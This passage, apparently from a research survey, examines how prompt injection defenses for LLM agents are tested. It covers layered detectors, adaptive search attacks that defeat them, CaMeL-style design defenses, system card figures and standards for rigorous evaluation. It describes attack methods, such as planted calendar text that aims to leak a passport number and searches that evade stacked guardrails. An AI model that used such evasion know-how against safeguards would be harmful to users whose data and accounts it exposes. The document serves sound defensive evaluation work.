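P(all fail) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂) × …

Every factor after P(F₁) is a failure rate among attacks that have already passed the earlier layers, which tend to be harder to stop. If four layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.01% of attacks get past all four. If the conditional rates are 10%, 50%, 60% and 80%, the product is 2.4%, or 240 times as high, although each layer may still miss only 10% of attacks on its own.

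All of these figures describe a fixed list of attacks, and none of them covers a new text that someone writes to pass every layer. For such an attacker, only a weaker statement holds. Let p(a) be the success rate of attack a against the whole stack and pᵢ(a) its success rate when layer i is the only defense. If every layer can only block, then

highest p(a) ≤ the smallest, over all layers i, of the highest pᵢ(a).

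A stack of defenses that only block text is therefore at least as robust as its best layer, though it may be no more robust if one text can get past every layer. A layer that rewrites the text or passes the task to another model could turn a failing attack into a working one, which could make the stack less robust than its best layer.

False alarms also accumulate. Two detectors that each flag 5% of harmless texts will together flag between 5% and 10%.

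### Combined image defenses in 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defenses for image classifiers produces a strong one. With full knowledge of each defense, they used a gradient-based search to attack three combinations on up to 100 images from each dataset.

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on an image and on two simplified copies, one with fewer colors and one with smoothed pixels. If the three outputs differ too much, it flags the image. Reducing colors removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. The designers had reported that the defense separated altered digits from natural ones with 99.74% accuracy when attacks ignored it, but the adaptive search succeeded on every image. On MNIST digits, the search needed changes with an average size of 1.38 with no defense, 3.86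 with color reduction alone and 4.76 with both simplifications, so combining them helped a little.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, the search found smaller successful changes against the combination (0.60) than against color reduction alone (0.95). An image that passes the combined check will almost always fool color reduction too, so the search against color reduction probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

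Another combination used classifiers that specialize in labels attackers often confuse, and treated disagreement among them as a warning sign. The search made all the relevant classifiers agree on a wrong label for every digit, but the changes had to be 81% larger than those needed to fool an ordinary classifier.

He, Wei and colleagues also joined three detectors that nobody had designed to work together. One examines the image, another examines the network's inner layers, and the third measures how unusual the network's last hidden layer looks. Before attacking all three at once, they made examples for each detector separately and replayed them on the others:

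| Examples made to fool | Fooled the image detector | Fooled the inner-layer detector | Fooled the last-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

A tester who had only the examples made for the last-layer detector would see at most 18% of them pass all three detectors. The adaptive search did much better by treating the three detectors as one and always using the most suspicious of their scores. It needed an average change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for a network with no detector, and both changes are too small to see.

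The 2017 paper attributes the stack's weakness to transfer, meaning that examples that fool one detector often fool another. The table supports this only in part, because examples made for the last-layer detector rarely fooled the other two. This low transfer did not protect the stack, because the attacker could search for examples that fooled all three detectors at once.

### Outside defenses around a trained model

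Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks on language models kept working "even when multiple guardrails are combined". They give no success rates for stacked detectors and don't say which ones they combined, so this remark is weak evidence about any particular stack.

Their results do include many two-layer systems, because they put each of seven outside defenses around Meta SecAlign 70B, a model that its designers had already trained to resist injections. They also put the same defenses around Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which the designers had trained it. The table shows the ASR of the evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo cases, the median number of queries before its first success, and the share of user tasks that Meta SecAlign completed:

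| Outside defense | ASR, Llama | ASR, Meta SecAlign | Queries, Llama | Queries, Meta SecAlign | Utility, Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 | 73% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 99% | 14 | 37 | 68% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 100% | 99% | 17 | 37 | 79% |
| Protect AI | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 | 34% |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 | 38% |
| Prompt Guard | 99% | 95% | 22 | 53.5 | 68% |
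| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 | 58% |
| MELON | 95% | 84% | 13 | 77 | 60% |

Training the model hardly changed how often the search eventually succeeded, except perhaps with MELON, but it slowed the search by a factor of two to six in every row. The medians exclude cases in which the search never succeeded.

The PIGuard row also shows that multiplying the effects of separate defenses can be badly misleading. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 35% of cases on plain Llama. PIGuard alone cut that to 1%, and Meta SecAlign's training alone cut it to 5%. If the two reductions were independent, the attack should succeed against both defenses together in 35% × 1/35 × 5/35, or about 0.14%, of cases. The measured rate was 0%, close to the prediction, but the search succeeded against the same pair in 64% of cases.

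### Gemini with a warning and with training

Shi and colleagues tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0 in a single scenario, in which a shared calendar event tries to make the model reveal the user's passport number. Without a defense, their best attack succeeded on all 500 test conversations. The table gives the highest ASR that any of three search methods reached, in percent:

| Defense | Attacks made without the defense | Attacks made against the defense |
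|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6 | 98.4 |
| Spotlighting | 75.2 | 82.4 |
| Paraphrasing of untrusted text | 77.4 | 95.2 |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8 | 75.0 |
| Model reviews its own response | 44.2 | 66.2 |
| Classifier compares response with untrusted text | 68.2 | 14.8 |
| Warning after untrusted text | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Classifier compares response with user's request | 0.4 | 3.0 |

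An attacker can use whichever kind of attack works better, so the larger number in each row is the relevant one. The most robust defense was the classifier that compares the response with the user's request. It never reads the untrusted text, so an attacker can influence it only through what Gemini does.

The researchers report one combination, the warning together with Gemini 2.5, which they had adversarially trained. With the TAP search, the four possible systems had these success rates:

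| Model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The two layers together lowered ASR more than either alone, as Shi and colleagues point out, but the warning accounted for nearly all of the reduction. It lowered ASR by almost 90 percentage points on each model, while moving from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 lowered it by about five points. Gemini 2.5 also differs from 2.0 in more than this training. Shi and colleagues don't say whether they ran the search again with both layers in place. If they reused texts from an earlier search, the 6.2% is a result for transferred attacks.

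The warning and the training are also closely related. To create training examples of correct behavior, the researchers added the same warning to Gemini's prompt and kept the responses in which the attack failed. Gemini 2.5 therefore learned in part to respond as if the warning were in its prompt, so an attack that gets around the warning might also get around the training.

The warning also has practical limits. It tells the model not to expose private information, even though a user may sometimes want to share it. The researchers suspect that the warning and the classifiers suit this simple scenario, where the attacker needs only one tool call, and may do worse against attacks with several steps.

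### Nine configurations and an output filter

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report a combination of defenses that never failed. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets, such as a database access ID, and had another copy of the model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round and revised them based on the responses and a score. It earned 0.30 for a secret revealed verbatim, 0.10 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words from the system prompt.

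The nine configurations were no defense, six single defenses, all six together, and all of them except an output filter. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any response containing pieces of the system prompt. The other five single defenses looked fairly strong after 25 rounds, but each reached a score of at least 0.9 when the attacker kept going. Input screening lasted 39 rounds, security rules in the prompt 49 and delimiters 84. An instruction hierarchy lasted 247 rounds, and rules placed at both ends of the prompt lasted 277. The output filter leaked nothing, alone or with the other defenses, in what the study gives as 15,000 attacks. (It also describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000, so the smaller number may refer to each configuration.)

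This result is much weaker evidence about agents than it seems. The attacker was the chat user, and the only goal was to obtain known strings. The test included no planted content and no tools to misuse. An exact filter suits that task because the defender can list in advance everything that must not appear, which is impossible for harmful payments or misleading emails.

The zero is also almost guaranteed, because the filter blocks responses that contain text from the system prompt, and the scorer counts a leak only if it finds such text in the response. A reworded or encoded secret would pass the filter, but the scorer would give it zero. The attacker learned from that score, so it was never rewarded for the one kind of leak that could succeed. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work at Swept AI, a company that sells such testing, acknowledge that both the filter and the scorer miss encoded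 and paraphrased leaks. They still conclude that application code must enforce security boundaries, which is sound advice, but their experiment provides little support for it.

The test without the output filter is more informative about layering. The remaining five defenses together let through 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, and no leak scored above 0.10, so no response contained a complete secret verbatim. Each of the five had failed almost completely on its own in under 300 rounds, whereas the stack lasted all 500. But this was a single run, and the individual defenses had typically held for a long time before failing suddenly, so a longer attack might have ended differently.

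### What layers can achieve

Combining defenses can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker can beat them all, because many attackers are not determined. Someone who plants the same text on thousands of web pages is in effect running a fixed attack. Nasr and colleagues are otherwise very critical of detectors, but they agree that detectors stop some unsophisticated and opportunistic attempts. In their tests, AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against Meta SecAlign combined with PIGuard or MELON.

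Layered defenses also make attacks take more queries and easier to notice. The median successful search took 77 queries against Meta SecAlign with MELON, compared with 13 against plain Llama with MELON. If an attacker has to send every attempt to the real system, and each of the 76 failures has a 5% chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.95^76, or about 98%, though alerts only help if someone reads them.

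Some layers limit the damage from an attack instead of its chance of success. The expected loss is roughly the probability that the attack succeeds times the loss if it does. If an attack has a 2% chance of moving $10,000, the expected loss is $200. Halving the success rate cuts that to $100. A $100 cap on payments cuts it to $2, even with the success rate still at 2%. The attacker can try to split a large payment into many small ones, so the cap has to apply to the total.

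These arguments support combining layers that fail for different reasons. Two text classifiers may both accept the same attack written as a polite business email, but a payment cap doesn't depend on the wording. For the same reason, removing the agent's access to payments during tasks that don't need it probably adds more protection than a third detector.

### Designs that restrict what an injection can do

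Some designs take this idea much further and rely on the structure of the program for security. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Shi and colleagues write that such designs treat the model as "an untrusted component".

CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models and ordinary code. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. The reading model processes untrusted text, for instance to extract a date from an email, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy and refuses calls that violate the policy.

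The program depends only on the user's request. Untrusted data can affect the values that go into a tool call and which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a call that the program doesn't contain. When a user asks for a summary of an email, the program has no payment step, so no wording in the email can cause a payment. This follows from the system's design, so it also holds for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. No such argument exists for detectors and trained models, so their designers have to rely on attack tests.

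Related designs apply the principle in simpler ways. With a tool filter, the model selects the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data and then loses access to the rest. IPIGuard plans the tool calls in advance as a dependency graph. An even stricter design could limit the agent to a fixed list of actions and never let it read their results.

The guarantee still leaves a good deal to test:

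- **The code:** An interpreter can contain mistakes. If it labels a shared calendar as the user's own data, for example, an outsider's text gains the user's authority.
- **The policy:** Someone has to decide which values may go where. If a user asks the agent to pay an attached invoice, the payment belongs in the program and the account number has to come from the attachment. Only the policy, or a user who checks the number, can stop a false one.
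- **The content of answers:** In the competition's example of the hidden deadline, CaMeL would stop the agent from marking the notice as read, because a summary doesn't need that step. But an injection could still persuade the reading model to leave the deadline out.
- **Tasks that depend on the data:** A user may ask the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests. The planning model can't write a complete program for this without giving the email some control.

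Nasr and colleagues did not test these designs, but they recommend testing them on tasks where the data influences the plan. They also note that such designs suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce utility, so developers may loosen the restrictions to make an agent more useful. If they do, a test should cover the version that people use.

### Tests with and without safeguards

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, come closest to a public measurement of how much protection a company's safeguards add to its model. According to VentureBeat's summary of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment,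 no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

The safeguards lowered the attack success rate on computer tasks, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in more than half of the cases. The two rates are consistent with 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios. If there were only 14 scenarios, the difference is just three successes, and the benefit of the safeguards is very uncertain.

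Later models resisted attacks much better on their own. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attacks on computer tasks succeeded 0.43% of the time against that model with extended thinking. In a test of browser agents without safeguards, one of 148 attacks succeeded. Safeguards could at most prevent that one success, so the test can hardly measure what they add. Measuring that would require a stronger attacker.

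Figures from different cards also don't form a reliable trend. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The attack success rate on coding for the older Opus 4.6 was 0%. Opus 4.8 may have been more vulnerable, but Anthropic may equally have used a stronger attacker or harder scenarios.

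Safeguards can also change which model an attacker faces. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes switch a task from Claude Fable 5.1 to another model. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that every successful attack in the system card's attack tests ran on this fallback model. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed them all, whatever kind of attacks they were. Because this layer can reroute tasks as well as block them, the full stack may be weaker than the main model alone.

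Comparable figures for OpenAI's and Google's products are hard to find. Shi and colleagues tested the Gemini model directly, but the public version has further guardrails that affect how often attacks succeed. OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.6 Sol are also for the model, not a product. GPT-Red attacked a working vending-machine agent, but the test had only three goals, too few to estimate a success rate.

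Very few public tests cover a whole deployed system. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch their filters off, and Nasr and colleagues mostly tested one outside defense at a time. Companies have reasons to be cautious, since an attack on a live service can harm users and a detailed report can help attackers. None of the tests described here attacked a complete agent with all its layers of defense and then repeated the attack with each layer removed in turn. User confirmation is the least tested layer, because a benchmark like AgentDojo has no user who might approve a false payment when tired.

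## What a test of a defense should require, 2019 to 2026

Most of the current rules for testing prompt injection defenses began as advice about image classifiers. In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote guidelines for testing defenses against adversarial examples, because other researchers had quickly found serious flaws in the tests of most published defenses. They started from the difference between average and worst-case errors. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for that input deliberately.

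Carlini and colleagues asked designers to state a threat model, since nobody can refute a claim without one, and then to try as hard as possible to break their own defense. They called resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defense "an absolute bare-minimum". Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their 2017 re-test of detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker. They later regretted not stating this reason explicitly, and discouraged other researchers from citing their paper to justify such tests.

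The guidelines include a long checklist, with a warning that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could meet every item, and the adversarial training of Madry et al., one of the strongest defenses of the time, did not meet them all. Tramèr et al. tried to teach the reasoning behind an attack rather than provide a checklist in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They described their work on each defense in the order they did it, and reported on every defense they initially selected.

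Researchers adapted these rules to language models in 2025. In January, CAISI recommended that testers keep improving shared benchmarks, adapt attacks to each system, report results by task and allow repeated attempts. Jia and colleagues added requirements for utility and task variety, and Nasr and colleagues argued that tests should use human attackers and not rely on automatic scoring. Official standards are at an earlier stage. In January 2026, a Federal Register notice (2026) requested evidence that could inform CAISI's methods and guidelines for agent security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft published in November, proposes common terms for later standards and practice guides. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until December 18.

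### The claim and the attacker

A threat model for an agent should name where the attacker can write, which actions count as harm, what the attacker knows, and whether the attacker can practice on a copy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes an attacker who controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows the whole design and can revise attacks, but can't change the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules. The paper also points out that most threat models assume that whatever the user types is safe, even though an outsider may trick the user into pasting in text that contains an injection.

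The threat model should also specify the attacker's budget. *AutoPI* (2026) repeats earlier advice to state the number of attempts behind every result, and reports ASR as a function of that number. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust target. As a target, it resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget.

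Nasr and colleagues prefer not to limit the attacker's computation, because they want to know whether a defense works. They argue that a defense that a cluster of processors can break in a day is far less secure than good cryptography. A tester can use the largest compute budget available and also report results at smaller budgets.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a test should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and an outsider can often work out a product's design by using it. Nasr and colleagues extend this principle to human red teamers and recommend that companies give them the details of every defense in the system. When a defense enforces rules on actions, there may be no detector to evade, so an informed attacker looks for a harmful action that the rules permit. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* notes that researchers haven't agreed on how to model this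 attacker. A tester could at least list the harmful actions that the rules permit and aim attacks at those.

The 2019 guidelines also give the attacker access to the entire defense. For an agent, this includes its filters, permissions and any model it falls back on, because a weakness may lie in how the parts interact. The tester should repeat the attack with each protective part removed. If attacks still fail with all of them removed, something unrelated to the defense is probably stopping them, such as an error in how the test formats tool calls.

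Testers need several kinds of attacker because each misses different weaknesses. People in the 2025 contest found attacks that automated search had missed, and a year later OpenAI's GPT-Red found many that people had missed. Carlini and colleagues warn that running several nearly identical attacks adds little, and that a tester shouldn't rely only on the attack used to train the defense. CAISI recommends contests partly because the newest models increasingly resist known attacks, so testing them with a fixed set no longer reveals much. A small research group can't hire hundreds of people, so Nasr and colleagues suggest that its members spend some time attacking their own defense by hand, then release it in a form that others can easily attack.

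### Tasks, scoring and utility

Testing an attack on held-out tasks, as CAISI's red teamers did, shows whether it works in general or only in the situations it was tuned on. Held-out tasks matter less when the threat model lets the attacker practice on the exact task, for example by running a separate search for each case. Tasks that the developer used to build or tune the defense should never count, whatever the threat model allows. Jia and colleagues also ask for many different injected requests, since a defense may have learned to resist just one. The tasks also need to be checked for bugs. CAISI had to fix several in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before using them.

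A test should also report results for each task, because some successful attacks do much more damage than others. One of CAISI's five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to send the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and email the user a ransom demand.

Results for repeated attempts depend on how random the agent's output is. He and colleagues set the randomness to zero for every model in their tests, so the same input always produced the same output. This setting makes results easy to reproduce, but it also means an attacker gains nothing by sending the same text twice. If the real agent's output varies, the tester should measure repeated attempts with the settings that customers use.

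A report needs to measure utility both with and without attacks. The measurement without attacks exposes an agent that refuses everything. Utility under attack matters because, if a detector stops the whole task whenever it sees an injection, anyone who can email the user can stop the agent by sending an obvious injection. These figures also let a buyer weigh a defense's protection against the loss in utility. CaMeL, which separates planning from reading, reportedly completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended agent.

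Comparing a defended model with a weak baseline can hide a loss of utility. Jia and colleagues compared StruQ and SecAlign each with its own undefended model, instead of the weaker model that the designers had used. A judge preferred StruQ's answers only 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%, whereas two equally good models would each win about half the time.

Jia and colleagues want tests of detectors to report the share of clean texts flagged and the share of injections missed. Many papers instead report AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen injection a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean text. A detector can have a high AUC even if its threshold is badly set. Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 on the multiple-choice questions but missed most of the injections there, and Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.92 on the text tasks but flagged most of the clean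 texts there. Even flagging 1% of clean texts can be a burden. If one email in 10,000 contains an injection, a detector with that rate raises about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

A test also needs a check on its scoring. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that a defense could use the language model that judges the test as its output filter. It would then block every response the judge considers unsafe and get a perfect score, even if the judge misses many harmful ones.

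Ordinary code is usually better than a language model for checking whether an agent took an action. Dziemian and colleagues used code to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model to score how well the final answer hid it, from 0 to 10. Of their 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks. To succeed, an attack needed more than 7 points on every criterion, a threshold the organizers based on earlier contests and didn't tune on the new data. Nasr and colleagues checked successful attacks by hand, which removes false successes. Finding successes that a scorer missed also requires checking a sample of the recorded failures.

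### Controls on the attacker

When an attack fails, the tester needs evidence that it could have succeeded. Carlini and colleagues recommend running the same attack on a similar system without the defense. They also recommend trying a new attack method on defenses that others have already broken, or on a model with a deliberate weakness. The searches that earned no reward in 2026 show why this evidence is necessary.

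*AgentSecBench* (2026) pairs every attacked task with a control, which is the same task without the injection. If the agent takes the forbidden action in both versions, the injection probably didn't cause it.

The tester should also plot attack success against search effort. The 2019 guidelines suggest doubling the number of steps in a search and checking whether it finds more. If the curve is still rising, the search stopped too early, and its last value understates what the same attacker could achieve with more steps. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because it can come from a good search that has found everything it can or from a search that can't find anything. A flat line at zero therefore means little unless the same search breaks the undefended system.

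A third control is to run transferred attacks alongside the adaptive search. If they succeed where the search fails, the search needs improvement. Until then, the report should count a case as broken if either attack breaks it.

### A proper use for fixed and transferred attacks

A test with fixed attacks requires few resources, so a developer can repeat it after every change to check that a known failure hasn't returned. Transferred attacks can also reveal gradient masking. For this purpose, Carlini and colleagues recommend creating the attacks on a model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same model before the defense was added. They also suggest creating attacks that fool several source models, since these transfer better.

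Evaluators should label the result of a replayed-attack test as a lower bound on vulnerability. If 12 of 300 replayed attacks work, they can report an attack success rate of 4% but shouldn't describe the system as 96% secure.

### An imaginary report

Suppose a company announces that its email agent, protected by a new detector, withstood all of 300 prompt injections. If the trials were independent and each had a chance p of success, the probability of no successes would be (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

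p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The company can therefore claim an upper bound of about 1% with 95% confidence. With n trials and no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials.

This bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 300. If the company sampled them from a public list, the bound applies to the average attack on that list. It doesn't limit the chance of success for an attacker who studies the detector and writes a new text.

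The trials may also not be independent. Suppose the company took ten published texts and put each one into 30 emails. If the detector recognizes a text wherever it appears, the test has only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. Automated attackers create the same problem when they produce a large collection of injections that repeats one attack, as Zorz reports. Deep and colleagues recorded zero leaks in 15,000 attacks on an output filter. The same formula doesn't apply there, though it would give a bound of 0.02%, because the attacks evolved from one another and the scorer couldn't detect a reworded leak.

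Suppose the company runs the same 300 trials without the detector, and only six succeed. The other 294 would have failed anyway, so only six trials test the detector. Stopping all six is consistent with missing as many as 39% of the attacks that would otherwise work, because a detector with that miss rate would still stop all six about 5% of the time (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05).

A better test might produce a report like the one in the last column:

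| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Stops prompt injection | Resists outsiders who can send the user email |
| Attackers | Ten published texts | The same texts, an automated search and two people, all with a description of the detector |
| Budget | One attempt | Up to 200 attempts per task |
| System | Agent and detector | Complete product, then the product with each protection removed |
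| Tasks | Used in development | 40 new tasks chosen at random |
| Successes without the detector | Not tested | 36 of 40 |
| Successes with the detector | 0 of 300 | 3 of 40 on the first attempt, 14 of 40 within 200 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | Not tested | 81% without the detector, 74% with it, 66% under attack |
| Scoring | Language model | Code, with samples of successes and failures checked by hand |

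The second report looks worse for the company but is far more useful to a buyer. The detector cut the success rate of an informed and persistent attacker from 90% to 35%, and lowered ordinary utility by seven percentage points. With only 40 tasks, the attacker's true success rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 50%. A stronger attacker's rate could be higher still.

### The case for testing against weaker attackers

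These requirements assume an attacker who knows a great deal and can keep trying. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) argues that such attackers are rare and that the drawbacks of preparing for them are too great. Attacking a defended model well takes expertise, and companies can keep a model's weights secret, limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones. An attacker can still easily download public models, make adversarial images with known methods and hope that they transfer. *PubDef* proposes this attack as the threat model for practical defenses. It especially suits systems such as login checks, where an attacker whose first attempt fails may be caught at once.

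They tested their own defense thoroughly within those limits. They combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods to produce 264 transferred attacks, and reported accuracy against the strongest. On CIFAR-10 photographs, their classifier kept 88.6% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the best classifier trained to resist attackers with full access. Without an attack, their classifier was right on 96.1% of images and the other on 85.3%, so users of the other classifier would see more errors even if no expert ever attacked it.

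The defense also generalized to attacks it wasn't trained on. Sitawarin and colleagues trained it on only four of the 264 attacks, and its accuracy against the strongest of the other 260 was 1.7 percentage points lower than against those four.

A similar argument applies to agents. Someone who plants an injection on a public web page may never see how any agent responds, and the injections that researchers collected from real pages in 2025 and 2026 rarely worked without modification. Dziemian and colleagues call their contest "more permissive than typical real-world conditions" because participants knew more than most real attackers would. They warn against treating the contest's rates as the frequency of real attacks.

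Adaptive tests also take a lot of computation. He and colleagues ran theirs on 40 cases, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* limited its comparison with earlier attacks to 80 scenarios to save computation. Such small samples make the results imprecise. In the 80-scenario comparison, an existing attack tool succeeded in 2 scenarios and the paper's own attacker in 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

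The results are also hard to compare. The same paper reports that many earlier adaptive attacks lack code that others can run. *AgentSecBench* gives every defense the same attacks and excludes adaptive attackers, because it holds that a comparison "is not meaningful" if one defense faces a stronger attack than another. Rando and colleagues note that companies update closed models without notice, so a later researcher may be testing a different system under the same name. They think science would advance faster on narrow, exactly defined problems, even if these are less realistic.

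### Replies

The transfer-only threat model depends on keeping attackers from practicing, which is harder for agents than for a login check. An attacker can often open an account, use the same agent as the victim and send injections to their own mailbox. Failed attempts harm nobody, so nobody complains. Papernot and colleagues needed only 800 queries to train a useful substitute for a commercial image classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private substitute this way and might get past their defense.

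In the paper's own measurements, the classifier's accuracy depended heavily on the access the attacker was assumed to have. An attacker with the weights reduced it to 0%, and a search with 1,000 queries reduced it to 8.8%. Adding random noise to counter such searches raised it back to 79.8%, about the same as a classifier trained against stronger attackers and given the same noise (78.9%). The defense therefore depends on the noise, so the noise needs an adaptive test too.

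A contest's permissive setting makes its success rate an unreliable forecast of real attacks, but the weaknesses that participants found are harder to dismiss, since an attacker may eventually learn what they knew. A company can test the same system against both a restricted attacker and an informed one. If the informed attacker does much better, the system's security depends on keeping certain facts secret, and the company can try to protect them.

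Cost limits how many adaptive tests a developer can run, but doesn't justify running none. A developer can run fixed attacks on every case and adaptive attacks on a random sample. The sample must be random for its results to represent the other cases. He et al. instead rebuilt their 40-case subset for each model from cases that were already vulnerable, which saves effort but makes models hard to compare.

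For a fair comparison, testers can standardize the attacker instead of the attack texts. Every defense would face the same attacker model, tasks and number of queries, but the attacker would search for attacks against each defense separately. The search method may still work better against some defenses than others, which is another reason to use more than one method. Publishing the attacker's code would address the complaint about reproducibility, but it could also enable misuse.

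A narrow claim about a defense is sound if the designers state its limits. Sitawarin and colleagues say that their defense suits only models whose weights stay secret, and that it covers only small changes to each pixel. A developer of an agent could likewise claim resistance to a named collection of injections that nobody has adapted to the product. Such a claim can help a buyer who worries mainly about text planted indiscriminately on the web. It becomes misleading if the developer shortens it to "resists prompt injection" in an announcement. Sitawarin was later a main contributor to the paper by Nasr and colleagues, and the positions of the two papers are compatible as long as each claim matches its test.

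### Testing again after changes

A test result applies to one version of a system. A new model, system prompt, tool or filter can create or remove a weakness, so a test report should record the version of each and the date of the test. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Re-testing would be practical even without the proof, because both products and attacks change every few months.

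After changing a system, the developer can first rerun every attack that has ever worked. This quickly finds old weaknesses that have returned, but the patched system may still fail against a slight variation of the same attack. The developer therefore runs a new adaptive search next, which can start from the attacks that worked before. Changing one component at a time makes it easier to see which change caused a difference. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method for agents that combines adaptive attacks with this kind of variable isolation.

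Published figures also need updating when later attacks lower them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense that claimed 99% accuracy, which later attackers reduced to 80%. New defenses should be compared with the 80% figure. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Missing code was one reason for this. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the defenses from ICLR 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating their security.

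### Sharing attack data

Researchers need successful attacks to check a result or improve a defense, but criminals can use the same attacks. The risk is greater than with most image attacks because a working prompt injection is often a readable message that someone can copy into an email. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their methods, but published them anyway, arguing that defenses that only appear robust are the greater danger. They also told the companies whose models they used in their human contest about its purpose and scope.

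Dziemian and colleagues limited access to their data according to who could use it safely. Anyone can download the test environment and the 95 attacks that failed on every closed model, but not the main collection. Participating companies received only the attacks on their own models and on open models, while CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute received everything. Other developers can ask the organizers to test a model on the full collection without receiving the attacks. The paper only outlines the most widely effective attack templates.

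The texts that broke the most robust model also worked on many others, so publishing them would put the most systems at risk. Keeping them private also stops developers from training on the test. But outsiders then can't inspect the attacks or the scoring, and must trust the organizers' counts. A report can reduce this problem by publishing its tasks, scoring code, budgets and results for each case, and by letting an independent group examine the unpublished texts under an agreement.

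A test of each new model version needs new attacks, because companies may train on the ones they receive. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold regular contests with new scenarios and the latest models, and hope to publish updates every quarter.
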